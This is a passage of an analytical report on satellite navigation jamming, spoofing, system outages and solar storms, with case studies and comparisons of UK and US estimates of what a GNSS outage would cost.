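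Percentage increases are even harder to use than totals. EconoTimes reports that ICAO's spoofing rate rose by 500% between January 2023 and September 2024, and that the UN's disarmament research institute estimated a 500% rise between January and August 2024. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quotes Willie Walsh, head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, as giving a 500% rise between 2023 and 2024. These figures cover different periods, so they don't confirm one another.

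The newest figures from IATA (2026) put reported jamming in 2025 at 67% above its 2023 level and reported spoofing at 193% above, or almost three times as high. Walsh's earlier figure would put spoofing in 2024 at six times its 2023 level. Together, the two figures imply that spoofing halved between 2024 and 2025. IATA does not report such a fall, and it may have changed what it counts. In July 2026, EASA reviewed recent data from its own network of analysts and found that the interference had become more intense, more sophisticated and more severe in its effects.

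Jamming reports could also fall without any fall in jamming, if crews come to regard it as routine and stop reporting it. EASA now lets airlines leave out jamming that had no effect on safety, because those reports were a burden to process and added little. It still wants airlines to report every spoofing event.

### The North Sea on 9 November 2026

On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the southern North Sea and the Netherlands lost GPS. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* (2026), an analysis on an aviation data site, reports that the interference affected about 80 aircraft and lasted from 18:08 to 18:27 Dutch time.

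Seven aircraft had navigation problems while landing at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. According to Dutch news organisations' accounts of the radio traffic, cited in *Dozens of planes lose GPS near Schiphol in jamming attack* (Gore-Langton, 2026), one KLM crew had lost both of its GPS systems, and pilots on a Scandinavian Airlines flight reported jamming to the tower. The interference affected the aircraft's RNP navigation, and controllers guided the crews to safe landings, according to the news agency report in *Gps-signaal van tientallen vliegtuigen bij Schiphol verstoord* (Dagblad010, 2026). A spokesperson for air traffic control said that jamming was a plausible cause and that safety had not been affected.

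HEXBIRD's analysis also estimated where a source would have to be to reach the aircraft that lost their signal. It placed the source at sea level in open water north of the island of Texel, so the source was probably a ship. The American data analyst John Wiseman gave Dutch journalists the same location, but the two accounts may describe a single piece of work, so they do not necessarily confirm each other.

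Identifying the ship requires further evidence. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the area, including three in an arms convoy with a Russian naval escort. The European Union had already sanctioned those three for carrying weapons between North Korea, Iran and Russia. This makes Russia the obvious suspect, but it shows only that Russian ships were near the estimated source. Gore-Langton notes that there is no proof against them and that the Dutch digital infrastructure inspectorate is investigating.

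The RNT Foundation, a campaign group, went further in *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), which attributes the interference to Russian naval vessels and treats it as a possible escalation against NATO. It also describes this as the first time in memory that jamming had reached so far west of Kaliningrad, the Russian territory on the Baltic coast. That seems wrong, because GeenStijl's *Ministerie bevestigt* (2026), a Dutch blog post that draws on the national press, describes an 18-minute episode on 23 July 2026 over the sea between Britain and the Netherlands, which also affected dozens of aircraft.

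Even a firm identification of the source would not establish the motive. Peter Wijninga, a defence expert at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, thought the episode fitted a pattern of hybrid warfare meant to spread fear and confusion in Europe. But a naval escort might also jam satellite signals to protect its convoy from drones, without considering the effect on Schiphol. The published evidence fits both explanations.

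The counts did not register the episode. EASA's 30-day list of 25 November covers the date but includes no Dutch region, and GPSJAM's daily map showed nothing unusual, according to HEXBIRD. Nineteen minutes is just over one per cent of a day, and 80 aircraft are a small share of a day's traffic in that airspace. These maps are good at showing where interference is chronic, but they can completely miss a short burst near a busy airport.

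### The case against Russia elsewhere

Suspicion fell on Russia so quickly because of a long record of interference further east. Six days earlier, on 3 November, interference affected almost the whole length of NATO's eastern border. RNTF's *(Putin's electronic wall) GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank* (2026) reproduces a news report on a map of this interference, which the Italian flight-tracking project ItaMilRadar made from aircraft data. The worst disruption formed a nearly continuous band from the southern Baltic through Lithuania, eastern Poland, Romania and Bulgaria to the western Black Sea. Some of the densest interference was near Kaliningrad and along Poland's borders with Belarus and Ukraine.

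Interference that recurs for years around the same territory is much better evidence of who is responsible than ships that happened to be nearby on one evening. In October 2025 ICAO formally condemned Russia and North Korea over GNSS interference (Air Data News, *RAF jet loses GPS for three hours*). UN technical agencies rarely name states this way. Still, a map of where aircraft lose the signal doesn't show who is transmitting. Ukraine also interferes with satellite navigation to defend itself against drones, so interference over Romania or Moldova could come from either side of the war.

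Flights carrying politicians get the most attention, but they are often weak evidence of jamming. Air Data News lists three: the British defence secretary's RAF jet, which lost GPS for three hours in May 2026; a Spanish military aircraft that took the defence minister, Margarita Robles, past Kaliningrad in September 2025; and the aircraft that took the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025. The Commission said the Bulgarian authorities suspected Russia of jamming von der Leyen's flight. The tracking service Flightradar24 then reported that the aircraft had broadcast data showing good GPS signal quality from take-off to landing and had arrived about nine minutes late. Within days, the Bulgarian prime minister told parliament that there was no evidence of jamming.

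So the Plovdiv flight, probably the most famous case on the list, may not have met hostile interference. Neither of the other two flights shows that anyone targeted the passenger. Aircraft flying past Kaliningrad regularly lose GPS, whoever is on board.

### Ships

A ship's satellite receiver feeds the electronic chart, the autopilot on many vessels, and the radio equipment that sends the ship's position in a distress call. It also feeds the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's identity, position and course to everyone nearby. In 2008 the General Lighthouse Authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland tested a ship under deliberate jamming off the English coast. Alarms went off across the bridge as one system after another lost its position, and some equipment displayed false positions without any alarm.

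The crew can fall back on traditional seamanship: fixing the ship's position from radar echoes of the coast or compass bearings to landmarks, comparing the depth under the keel with the chart, and estimating progress from speed and heading. Unlike an aircraft, a ship can also slow down or anchor. But the crew needs to be using these navigation methods already. On a dark night in a narrow channel, an officer who has been watching only the electronic chart may have only a few minutes to discover that it is wrong.

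Ships publicly broadcast their positions over AIS, so anyone with tracking data can see when many of them report false positions at once. In an early case in June 2017, the captain of a ship in the Black Sea near the Russian port of Novorossiysk found that his GPS put him at an airport more than 30 kilometres away. At least 20 nearby ships appeared to be at the same airport. The US Maritime Administration issued a warning to ships. Nobody was hurt, and the crews could hardly miss an error that placed their ships at an airport.

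The largest recent figure comes from the Gulf, where war between Iran and the United States and Israel broke out in early 2026. RTÉ relayed a report that more than 1,100 vessels had experienced GPS interference near the Strait of Hormuz within 24 hours. The count shows how widespread the interference was but is a poor measure of the danger, because many of the ships may have been at anchor. Ship-tracking data also have a problem that aircraft data mostly lack. Some crews falsify their own AIS position to hide a visit to a port under sanctions, so a ship that appears in the wrong place isn't always a victim of interference.

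Few accidents have been attributed to jamming or spoofing, and their causes are disputed. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. The maritime data company Windward attributed this to GPS interference because the ship's broadcast position had been jumping around beforehand. The inference is reasonable, and this is probably the strongest case on record. But Windward sells this kind of analysis, and an accident investigator would also want to know what the bridge officers saw and which other instruments they checked.

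A month later, two tankers, Front Eagle and Adalynn, collided and caught fire in the Gulf of Oman during a surge of interference linked to fighting between Israel and Iran. Two days earlier, Front Eagle's broadcast position had appeared on land in Iran. Many commentators blamed the interference. The energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates, whose coast guard rescued Adalynn's crew, said the probable cause was a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships. Both explanations could be true, since a wrong position makes a misjudgement more likely. But two large ships on a collision course can normally see each other by radar and by eye, without using satellites.

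In the Baltic, people on shore have helped protect ships that lose satellite navigation. Finland's coast guard reported in 2024 that it had radioed ships that strayed off course when their satellite navigation failed. This is similar to air traffic controllers using radar to direct aircraft, and it works only where someone on land is monitoring the ships.

### Has interference caused a fatal crash?

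UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *GNSS* (2025) quotes Todd Humphreys, who runs a satellite navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, as saying that at least one fatal accident in Europe "can be traced to GNSS interference as a primary cause". It doesn't identify the accident. RNTF also asserts that interference has caused fatal aircraft crashes, but doesn't name any. According to GeenStijl, however, the Dutch aviation expert Melkert knows of no aircraft accident directly linked to jamming.

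Humphreys may have had in mind Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which crashed in Kazakhstan on 25 December 2024 and killed 38 people. Its crew lost satellite navigation while trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The interference may have made the landing harder and kept the aircraft in a dangerous area longer. An explosion outside the aircraft then damaged its controls, and President Putin later acknowledged that Russian air defence missiles had gone off nearby. If this is the accident Humphreys meant, the missile is much more likely than the interference to have been the primary cause.

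A more recent crash has a fuller public record, including the sequence of events in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). Just before midnight on 13 May 2026, an air ambulance with two pilots and two flight nurses left Roswell, New Mexico, to collect a patient from the mountain town of Ruidoso. The US military was jamming GPS in the area that night, and a notice to pilots had announced it.

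About eight minutes after take-off, a controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and needed a heading. He first requested a satellite-based approach to Ruidoso's airport, then switched to an instrument landing system (ILS) approach because of the GPS loss. The controller steered the aircraft north to line it up and asked for the jamming to stop. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS.

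By about 00:07 the aircraft's ADS-B data had returned to normal. A minute later the crew reported that they could see Ruidoso and would land visually, and the controller cleared them to do so. At about 00:10 air traffic control told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft began to descend at about the same time. The Capitan Mountains lay between it and the airport, and there was no moon. At 00:15 it hit the mountainside at about 9,950 feet, and everyone on board died.

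The NTSB has not held GPS jamming to be a factor in the fatal King Air crash in New Mexico. Its preliminary report gives facts without analysis and does not link any factor to the accident, as AIN's *NTSB Preliminary Report Notes GPS Jamming in Fatal King Air Crash* (2026) points out. UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) incorrectly describes the report as the first in which the NTSB has held GPS jamming to be a factor. The final report is due in 2027.

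There are good reasons to think the jamming contributed. It gave the crew extra work at a busy moment. *Rep. Vasquez Demands DOT and DOD Briefing*, from the Office of Rep. Vasquez, makes this point about the series of radio calls the pilot had to handle. The jamming also led the pilot to give up the satellite-based approach he had requested. It resumed during the last five minutes, when a crew descending in the dark would most want a reliable picture of the terrain. The preliminary report does not describe what the cockpit displays showed then, so whether the jamming affected that picture is a question for the investigators.

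Other evidence suggests that the jamming was not the main cause. The airport's automatic weather station was out of service, and without its pressure reading pilots were not authorised to fly either of the airport's instrument approaches, even with working GPS. The crew knew about the jamming in advance, had controllers helping them, and chose to continue by eye in clear air. At least one satellite receiver on board, in a tracking device, recorded positions throughout the flight. The retired airline captain John Cox said that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane" and thought there had to be more to the crash (Funk, 2026, *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*).

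On this evidence, jamming is a plausible contributing factor in the New Mexico crash, but nobody has publicly shown that it was the primary cause of any fatal crash. Regulators would have to close large areas of airspace if jamming alone could bring down an aircraft, but if it is dangerous mainly in combination with darkness, mountains and a broken weather station, they can look for those combinations and stop the jamming or the flight when they occur.

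### Why so much interference has caused so few disasters

Most people who lose their signal are probably not the target. Of the 49 regions on EASA's 30-day list, 15 are inside Russia, including Novosibirsk and Irkutsk in Siberia. Russia has no obvious reason to endanger its own airliners, and a likely explanation is that it is defending cities and industry against Ukrainian drones. The list also includes Khartoum, Damascus, Baghdad and Yangon, all in countries with recent or continuing wars.

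Militaries also jam satellite navigation in peacetime, and in the New Mexico case the jamming was American. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Upcoming Jamming Activity Jul/Aug 2026* (2026) warned pilots of a "significant number" of planned jamming activities that summer. Such warnings help crews prepare, and controllers can ask for the jamming to stop. A government fighting a war offers neither advance warning nor a way to request a halt, even though international radio rules oblige states to prevent harmful interference.

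The accident figures so far are reassuring. IATA counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million airline flights in 2025. The most common types were tail strikes, landing gear failures, aircraft running off runways and damage on the ground. IATA has recorded no passenger or crew deaths since 2019 among airlines registered in the Middle East and North Africa, where interference is among the heaviest in the world. But these figures leave out the most exposed operators. IATA counts only aircraft certified for a take-off weight of at least 5,700 kilograms, and the air ambulance in New Mexico was lighter. Small operators often fly at night to remote airfields with fewer ground beacons, and their two pilots have no airline operations centre to call.

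Fallback procedures deserve much of the credit, but they can disrupt flights and take work to maintain. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), a risk assessment for airlines, notes that interference has forced some flights to reroute or divert. Crews need extra training, and authorities have to keep running old beacons that satellites had seemed to make redundant.

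The procedures also take up controllers' attention. While the New Mexico controller was guiding the air ambulance, the crew of one of the other aircraft had difficulty identifying the ground beacon the controller had sent them to and needed more help. EASA now asks air traffic control units to review regularly how many aircraft they can handle and how far apart to keep them. At Schiphol, controllers talked seven aircraft down during 19 minutes of interference, but many more would have been much harder to handle.

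## Faults in the satellite systems and solar storms

Satellite navigation can also fail without an attack. Operators have mistakenly sent wrong data to their own satellites, and a solar storm can disturb the signals of all four constellations at once. Some of these failures affected users on several continents within hours, and the operators have published a good deal about what went wrong. These failures are therefore some of the best evidence on how a common-mode failure unfolds.

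### How an error travels from the ground to the user

A navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time, but operators on the ground have to work out both. *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (Mediate, 2026) outlines how the US Space Force does this for GPS. Monitoring stations around the world record the satellites' signals. A master control station uses the recordings to predict where each satellite will be and how far its clock will drift. Ground antennas send these predictions to the satellites, which broadcast them to more than six billion users.

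The harm an error does depends on where it enters this chain. A receiver with enough satellites in view can ignore one whose clock has failed. The operators can then switch that satellite off, because GPS needs 24 working satellites and had 32 in April 2026. The extra satellites don't protect against a mistake in the ground calculations, since the operators would upload the mistake to them too.

### The GPS timing error of January 2016

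Because GPS time leaves out leap seconds, the satellites broadcast a correction for converting it to UTC:

UTC = GPS time − (leap seconds + fine offset)

In January 2016, the leap seconds totaled 17 and the fine offset was about two nanoseconds. When the operators retired their oldest satellite, a fault in the ground software produced a fine offset of about 13,000 nanoseconds (13 microseconds).

*GPS Receiver Impact from the UTC Offset (UTCO) Anomaly*, by Kovach, Mendicki and colleagues, reconstructs what happened next. The first satellite began broadcasting the error at 23:26 UTC on 25 January. The operators normally upload data to each satellite about once a day, at staggered times, so the error spread gradually. By 07:46 it had reached 15 of the 30 satellites. The operators did not notice the problem until users reported it. The US Air Force, which then ran GPS, confirmed it at 07:49 UTC,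 according to the statement in The American Surveyor's *GPS Ground System Anomaly*. The operators stopped uploading, found the cause, and had correct data on every satellite by 13:11, 13 hours and 45 minutes after the first faulty broadcast.

Positioning worked normally because receivers calculate position in GPS time and don't need the correction. The wrong correction was dated May 2014, so a timing receiver that followed the published specification would have rejected it as out of date and used another satellite's. Every place on Earth had at least one satellite with a correct version in view throughout. Many timing receivers did reject the bad data, but others accepted it. *The effects of the January 2016 UTC offset anomaly on GPS-controlled clocks* (Yao, Lombardi and colleagues, 2017) reports that "many thousands" of clocks were wrong by about 13 microseconds.

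That error is almost nine times the limit for a TDD phone network, but only about an eighth of the limit for a high-frequency trader in the EU. The error also varied between receivers, which may have been worse for phone masts than a uniform error, because two neighbouring masts with different equipment could end up 13 microseconds apart.

There is little evidence of how much harm this did. GPS World described recurring alarms and engineers losing sleep, but no market sell-off. Inside GNSS's *Answering the Call for a GNSS Back-up* reported "an unknown number of outages". Chronos Technology (2016), a timing company, found no effect on the ground-based eLoran signal in its comparison.

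### The Galileo outage of July 2019

In July 2019, users lost Galileo's service because the data on its satellites was too old to use, although the satellites themselves were working. *Galileo performance assessment*, from the EU's space agency EUSPA (then called the European GNSS Agency), explains that an equipment malfunction prevented the operators from refreshing the data. Receivers should not use Galileo data that is more than four hours old.

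Beutler (2019) checked this independently in *Galileo and its Outage in July 2019 from the IGS-MGEX Perspective*. Scientists who replace the broadcast data with their own more precise orbits and clock corrections could use Galileo throughout the outage. Their data showed that the satellites' clocks held steady to about a tenth of a nanosecond. A GLONASS failure in 2014 was worse in one respect, because it also disturbed receivers' tracking of the satellites.

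The trouble began on 10 July, during an upgrade of Galileo's control centres. The two centres normally back each other up, but the European Commission told Gutierrez that this backup was unavailable during the upgrade (*Lessons to Be Learned From Galileo Signal Outage*). An independent inquiry blamed mishandled and badly installed equipment (de Selding, *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper installation of equipment'*). On 15 July, 24 of the 26 satellites were still "not usable" (Euronews, *EU's sat nav system Galileo suffers major outage*, 2019). Service returned on 17 or 18 July, and the operators announced a full recovery on 22 July.

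Replacing the equipment would not have been enough to restart the system. Hubert explains in *The July Galileo Outage* that a satellite whose clock is three nanoseconds slow looks the same from the ground as one that is a metre further away. Operators can tell the two apart only by tracking the satellite for a long stretch of its orbit. They normally do this continuously, so each new estimate of its position and clock error is only a small adjustment to the last. After several days without good estimates, they had to start again.

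AIN's *Europe's Galileo GNSS Malfunction Was 'Major Incident'* (2019) reported that when Galileo malfunctioned, receivers that could also use GPS or another constellation kept working, while those that used only Galileo lost service. Many phone users probably noticed nothing. The incident is good evidence that a second constellation helps when the fault is confined to the first, but much weaker evidence about a week without GPS, because far more equipment depends on GPS alone.

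Companies that had built products around Galileo complained that the operators told them too little. One commentator told Gutierrez that the first notice came 14 hours after the failure. That was well within the 72-hour target for notifying users of unplanned faults, as given in the European GNSS Agency's *European GNSS (Galileo) Initial Services Open Service Quarterly Performance Report* (2019). The European GNSS Service Centre has since cut the target to 30 hours, which is still longer than the one day that American specialists expected mobile networks to work normally without GPS.

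### Aircraft receivers that failed together

In May 2025, airliners in several parts of the world began to lose both of their GPS receivers at once. Reports peaked around 21 May, and people suspected jamming, hacking and solar flares. According to OPSGROUP's *Worldwide GPS Dual Failure mystery solved* (2025), Boeing and two receiver manufacturers traced the failures to a single GPS satellite. The format of its data had changed, and one manufacturer's receivers could not handle the change. The failures were expected to end once the satellite's data returned to normal.

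The satellite was a spare, and the authorities had warned in a notice on the U.S. Coast Guard Navigation Center's *Current NANU* page that it and two others would broadcast test messages during 2025 while marked unhealthy. Receivers are not supposed to navigate by a satellite with that mark, but the mark did not prevent these failures.

At least eight US airlines reported problems on more than 150 aircraft, according to an interim briefing quoted in a post by Mann (2025) on an aviation mailing list. Airlines grounded many aircraft, most of them only until a reset cleared the fault, and some receivers recovered by themselves within 30 seconds. One airline also reported that an aircraft gave several false terrain warnings, similar to those that occur during spoofing.

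Six years earlier, a different manufacturer's receivers had failed on several airliners because their software misinterpreted GPS time updates, as Aviation Week's *Software Timing Error Caused Receiver Malfunctions* reported. An airliner carries two receivers in case one breaks, but if they are the same model, the same software error can stop both.

### Two failures at an American time laboratory

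The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps one of the country's two official time scales, had two failures in December 2025. On 6 December, the single atomic clock that supplied all the internet time servers at its Maryland campus failed. The servers' time jumped by about 10 milliseconds, according to the notice quoted in Feedbagel's *NIST Gaithersburg Atomic Clock Failure Causes -10ms Time Step*.

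On 17 December, NIST's campus in Boulder, Colorado, lost mains power in a planned cut ahead of severe weather, according to Patla (2025) in *NIST station missing data*. A backup generator ran for two days and then failed, and staff took about two hours to bring in another. NIST's *Update on Boulder Internet Time Services and atomic time scale* (2025) reports that batteries kept all the clocks running in the meantime. NIST's *Final update on Dec. 19 incident at Boulder site* (2025) says that the time supplied to Boulder's internet servers drifted by no more than 5 microseconds and that staff corrected the drift on 21 December.

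NIST concluded that the Boulder failure had not affected its internet users, because time sent over the public internet is typically uncertain by about a millisecond anyway. The Maryland error was at least 2,000 times larger than the Boulder error, although it involved only one clock. The Maryland servers depended on that clock alone, whereas Boulder averages many clocks.

Customers who need more precise time were more exposed. The failure affected some of NIST's direct fibre links. The most popular high-precision service instead uses GPS satellites to compare clocks. The customer and the laboratory each measure the same satellite's signal against their own clock, and then subtract one result from the other:

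(customer − satellite) − (laboratory − satellite) = customer − laboratory

The satellite's clock error cancels out. This service switched to clocks at another NIST campus without interruption. But it still needs a satellite signal, so it cannot replace GPS during jamming or a solar storm.

### Why the damage was limited

All these faults either ended quickly or left users with something else to rely on. The 2016 error lasted less than 14 hours, and half the satellites never broadcast it. Galileo was down for most of a week, but GPS still worked. The airliners had ground beacons and inertial systems, and NIST had other campuses.

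None of this contradicts the bleaker forecasts for mobile networks that O'Connor and colleagues collected, in which service deteriorates only after the first day. No fault has yet forced a whole country's phone masts to rely on their own clocks for several days.

The operators' published standards allow longer failures. The American standard for the accuracy of UTC from GPS has to be met only 95% of the time, usually measured over 30 days. Kovach and colleagues calculated that the time would have to be wrong for 36 hours to breach it. Galileo's target in 2019 was for an average user to be able to get a position 77% of the time, which allowed almost seven days of outage in a 30-day month. It met that target in July, with 81%, but missed two targets for supplying UTC. An operator can meet most of its targets and still leave a phone company without accurate time for longer than the company's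 own clocks can stay accurate.

### What a solar storm does to the signals

The Sun sometimes releases bursts of radiation and clouds of charged particles that disturb the ionosphere. Free electrons there delay satellite signals, which makes each satellite seem further away than it is:

extra distance in metres = 40.3 × N ÷ f²

N is the number of free electrons in a column one metre square along the signal's path, and f is the signal's frequency in hertz. At the main civil GPS frequency, 5 × 10¹⁷ electrons cause an error of about 8 metres. If a storm quadruples the number of electrons, the error grows to about 32 metres. A phone mast can tolerate the equivalent timing error, a tenth of a microsecond, but 32 metres is far too much for an aircraft that relies on satellites for its height while landing.

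Receivers that use two frequencies can correct for most of this delay if they still receive both signals. In a severe storm, the electrons form uneven patches that scatter the signals and make them flicker, an effect called scintillation. The receiver may then lose some or all satellites. Solar radio bursts can also overwhelm the signals across the daylit side of the Earth, and energetic particles can damage the satellites. Extra constellations help only if some of their signals pass through a calmer part of the ionosphere.

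Users who need the most accuracy notice errors first. During the solar storm of May 2024, the strongest in about two decades, some American farmers had to stop planting because their tractors' guidance, normally accurate to centimetres, became unreliable. Most drivers would not have noticed an error of a few metres.

### How ready Britain is for a severe storm

In 2025, the UK government estimated a 5–25% chance of severe space weather within five years, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (March 2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. If the risk is the same every year, that is about 1% to 5.6% a year, or roughly one such event every 18 to 100 years.

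The UK government plans for a solar storm about as large as the Carrington event of 1859, the largest on record, which disrupted telegraphs. A storm of that size could disrupt air travel for weeks, cause local power cuts and interrupt satellite navigation and timing. A 2022 estimate put the cost to the UK at around £9 billion. That figure covers all the effects of a storm, not just the loss of GNSS, and the NAO calls it uncertain.

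Power cuts would make the loss of satellite time harder to manage. Greg Sadlier of London Economics told Inside GNSS that the effect of a GNSS outage depends partly on its cause, because a severe solar storm may also interrupt communications satellites and the electricity supply. A phone mast could then be relying on a battery as well as its own clock, and it would stop working when the battery ran out, even if the clock was still accurate.

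Forecasters can give between 18 hours and four days' warning of a geomagnetic storm, but they can estimate its intensity accurately only about half an hour before it arrives. They can't give any warning of radio blackouts from solar flares. Britain has no space weather satellites of its own and relies on American data, some of it from satellites near or past the end of their expected lives. A European satellite called Vigil, to which Britain has committed about £300 million, should improve the forecasts, but it is not due to launch until 2031.

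The National Audit Office found that the government understood some effects well, such as local power cuts, but knew little about how even a short loss of satellite navigation would affect transport. The energy department, which was then coordinating the work, asked other departments for their sectors' response plans in 2023 and 2024 but received few replies. The plans for electricity and aviation were the most developed. For other sectors, departments blamed competing priorities, a lack of resources and poor contact with the industries. The science department took over coordination and asked for updated plans in February 2026, but nobody at the centre of government had checked whether the separate plans were good enough.

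The energy department held three discussion exercises in 2024. Other departments ran their own exercises and workshops, but the government had no system for learning from them, and it had never run a full simulation with local emergency responders. The NAO recommended testing several scenarios, including ones in which failures compound each other, and holding a command-post exercise with industry and local responders within three years.

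## What an outage would cost

Economists have estimated the cost of losing the satellite signals, excluding the other damage that a solar storm would do. In *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS*, the consultancy London Economics put the cost to Britain of a seven-day outage at £7.64 billion, or about £1.1 billion a day. The best-known American estimate is about $1 billion a day.

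The American economy is about seven times as large as the British one, and a pound was worth about $1.30 when economists made these estimates. Relative to the size of each economy, the British figure is therefore about ten times the American one. Britain surely doesn't depend on satellites ten times as heavily as the United States does, so most of the difference must come from the economists' assumptions.

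### The British estimate

London Economics wrote its study in 2021, and the government published it in 2023. The economists estimated what each sector that uses satellite navigation would lose if the signals failed across the whole UK for seven days. They chose that length to match the reasonable worst-case scenario in British risk planning, though they thought smaller and shorter disruptions more plausible. They assumed that existing backups would work as planned and that nothing else would fail at the same time.

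| Sector | Loss over seven days | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | £3,534 million | 46.2% |
| Road | £1,660 million | 21.7% |
| Maritime | £1,500 million | 19.6% |
| Surveying | £527 million | 6.9% |
| Agriculture | £224 million | 2.9% |
| Rail | £140 million | 1.8% |
| Aviation | £4 million | 0.1% |
| Everything else | £57 million | 0.7% |

Emergency services, road and maritime together make up 87.6% of the loss. London Economics expected emergency control rooms to be unable to handle demand properly, because callers would be harder to locate and calls would take longer. It valued this at £1.56 billion, and the loss of tracking for emergency vehicles and staff at another £1.97 billion. Most of the road loss comes from slower journeys, including those of drivers who never use satellite navigation but would be stuck in the same traffic. Ports account for £1.31 billion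 of the maritime loss, because automatic cranes would shut down and London Economics found no alternative for them.

Surveyors would lose more than farmers, railways and airlines combined. Aviation, which has the longest public record of interference, would lose only £4 million, because aircraft have many other ways to navigate. The total also counts losses in finance and telecoms as zero and includes no figure for energy.

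Much of the loss would not show up in national output. In an earlier estimate, from 2017, London Economics put the loss from a five-day outage at £5.2 billion. GeoConnexion's *Loss of GNSS services could cost UK £1bn daily says new report* divides this into £1.7 billion of lost output and £3.5 billion of lost "utility benefits", which are things people value that don't count as output, such as their own time. Comparing the total with GDP therefore overstates the damage to the economy.

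London Economics estimated that a 24-hour outage would cost £1.42 billion, mostly in emergency services and on the roads. That is about 30% more than the average daily loss in the seven-day outage.

### How the British total grew

Between the two studies the headline rose by 48%, from £5.15 billion to £7.64 billion. London Economics broke the increase down, in millions of pounds:

5,153.5 + 2,061.4 + 10.0 + 1,173.9 + 398.6 − 1,171.1 ≈ 7,626

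The largest increase, £2,061 million, comes from extending the outage from five days to seven. Newly identified uses added £10 million, wider use of satellite navigation added £1,174 million, and higher values for time and other effects added £399 million. Better holdover and resilience reduced the total by £1,171 million, almost exactly offsetting the growth in use. The cost per day rose by only about 6%.

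(The sum falls slightly short of the headline. The likely reason is an adding-up error among the smaller sectors, where the listed losses come to £564 million but the printed total is £583 million.)

The estimated loss in road navigation from an outage fell from about £379 million a day to £228 million. London Economics attributes the fall to drivers switching from built-in satnavs to smartphones, which can also work out their position from Wi-Fi hotspots and phone masts. The switch made road navigation more resilient, although nobody planned it as a defence against satellite failure.

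### The American estimate

O'Connor and colleagues, at the research institute RTI International, mainly studied how much GPS had benefited the American private sector since the 1980s, and estimated the benefit at roughly $1.4 trillion. The question of an outage came later, and the Department of Commerce chose 30 days as its length without knowing whether a solar storm or an attacker could cause a disruption that long. O'Connor and colleagues assumed that Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou would fail along with GPS.

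The estimate of $1 billion a day is an average over a 30-day outage, and some sectors would lose much less in the early days. For mobile networks, the middle estimate rises from $40 million on the first day to $456 million on the last, as masts' clocks drift apart. Port costs also rise as containers pile up. An outage of several weeks during the spring planting season could cost up to 50% more, because American farmers now plant with satellite-guided machinery and might miss the best time to sow.

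To value the services on people's phones, O'Connor and colleagues asked smartphone users what they would pay for them. The average answer was $13.17 a month for all location services, of which $8.11 was for turn-by-turn directions. The researchers assumed that an outage would wipe out the value of the directions but only half the value of the rest:

8.11 + ½ × (13.17 − 8.11) = $10.64 a month, or about 35 cents a day

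Across the country, the amount people would pay to keep these services came to $95 million a day. The researchers also asked how much money people would want to give up the same services for a month. The average answer was $150.97, more than eleven times what people would pay to keep them. Economists often find a gap like this. Using the second set of answers would have raised the consumer loss alone to about $1.1 billion a day and doubled the national total.

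### RAND's case that people would adapt

Congress asked in its 2017 defence act for a study of what the country would need to back up GPS. DHS commissioned the civilian part from a research centre run by the RAND Corporation. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021) was the most sceptical of the major studies. It concluded that the costs of losing GPS are "surprisingly low" given existing alternatives and people's ability to adapt.

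Mason and colleagues start with what would still work in an outage. Phones can get a rough position from masts and Wi-Fi, and banks and exchanges own good clocks. Maps made with the help of GPS stay accurate long after the signal disappears, so drivers can still look up a route and follow the street signs. Most drivers wouldn't need to do even that. In an American travel survey, 34% of car trips were journeys home, 17% were to work and about 20% were for shopping or errands. Mason and colleagues therefore doubted the 2017 British study's assumption that an outage would delay all road users by 18%.

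They made a similar case about ports. Crane drivers can work the cranes by hand, and staff can type in container locations. Both are slower, but most large American ports do not run two full shifts a day, so they could make up time by working longer hours. Estimates of losses from port closures also tend to count late cargo as lost. One study found that rerouting and other adjustments could cut the losses from a closure by almost 70%.

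RAND and RTI disagree about the cost to mobile networks. For RTI, O'Connor and colleagues' middle estimate for a 30-day outage is $10.4 billion, an average of $347 million a day and about a third of their national total. For RAND, Mason and colleagues put the loss at zero. Most American networks at the time used frequency-division duplexing (FDD), which does not need a shared time, and an industry body had told DHS that a typical large FDD mast could hold its frequency for a year without GPS. If calls did drop, people could redial, and drivers could park before phoning. Phone companies would meanwhile work to restore service, if necessary by driving atomic clocks to their sites.

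For emergency services, which O'Connor and colleagues did not value separately, Mason and colleagues made their own estimate. Drawing on research in Thailand, they calculated that an ambulance arriving one minute sooner has a 0.007% chance of saving a life and a 0.15% chance of preventing a hospital admission. They valued a life at $10 million and an avoided admission at 6% of that:

(0.00007 × $10 million) + (0.0015 × $600,000) = $1,600 a minute

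A Swedish study put the cost of delay higher, at $2,854 a minute. The United States has about 262 million emergency calls a year, or 718,000 a day. If losing GPS added two minutes of delay for every hundred calls, the cost would be about $32 million a day, using a value midway between the two studies. The full range of estimates was $11 million to $72 million a day.

The table compares the daily figures, in millions of dollars. O'Connor and colleagues used 2017 prices and Mason and colleagues used 2018 prices.

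| Sector | O'Connor and colleagues | Mason and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile telecoms | 347 on average | 0 |
| Ports | 224 | 229 |
| Commercial vehicle fleets | 138 | 141 |
| Consumer location services | 95 | 97 |
| Farming, average time of year | 41 | 42 |
| Farming, planting season | 503 | 514 |
| Emergency services | No separate estimate | 11 to 72 |
| Electricity | 9 | 9 |
| Finance | 0 | 9 |

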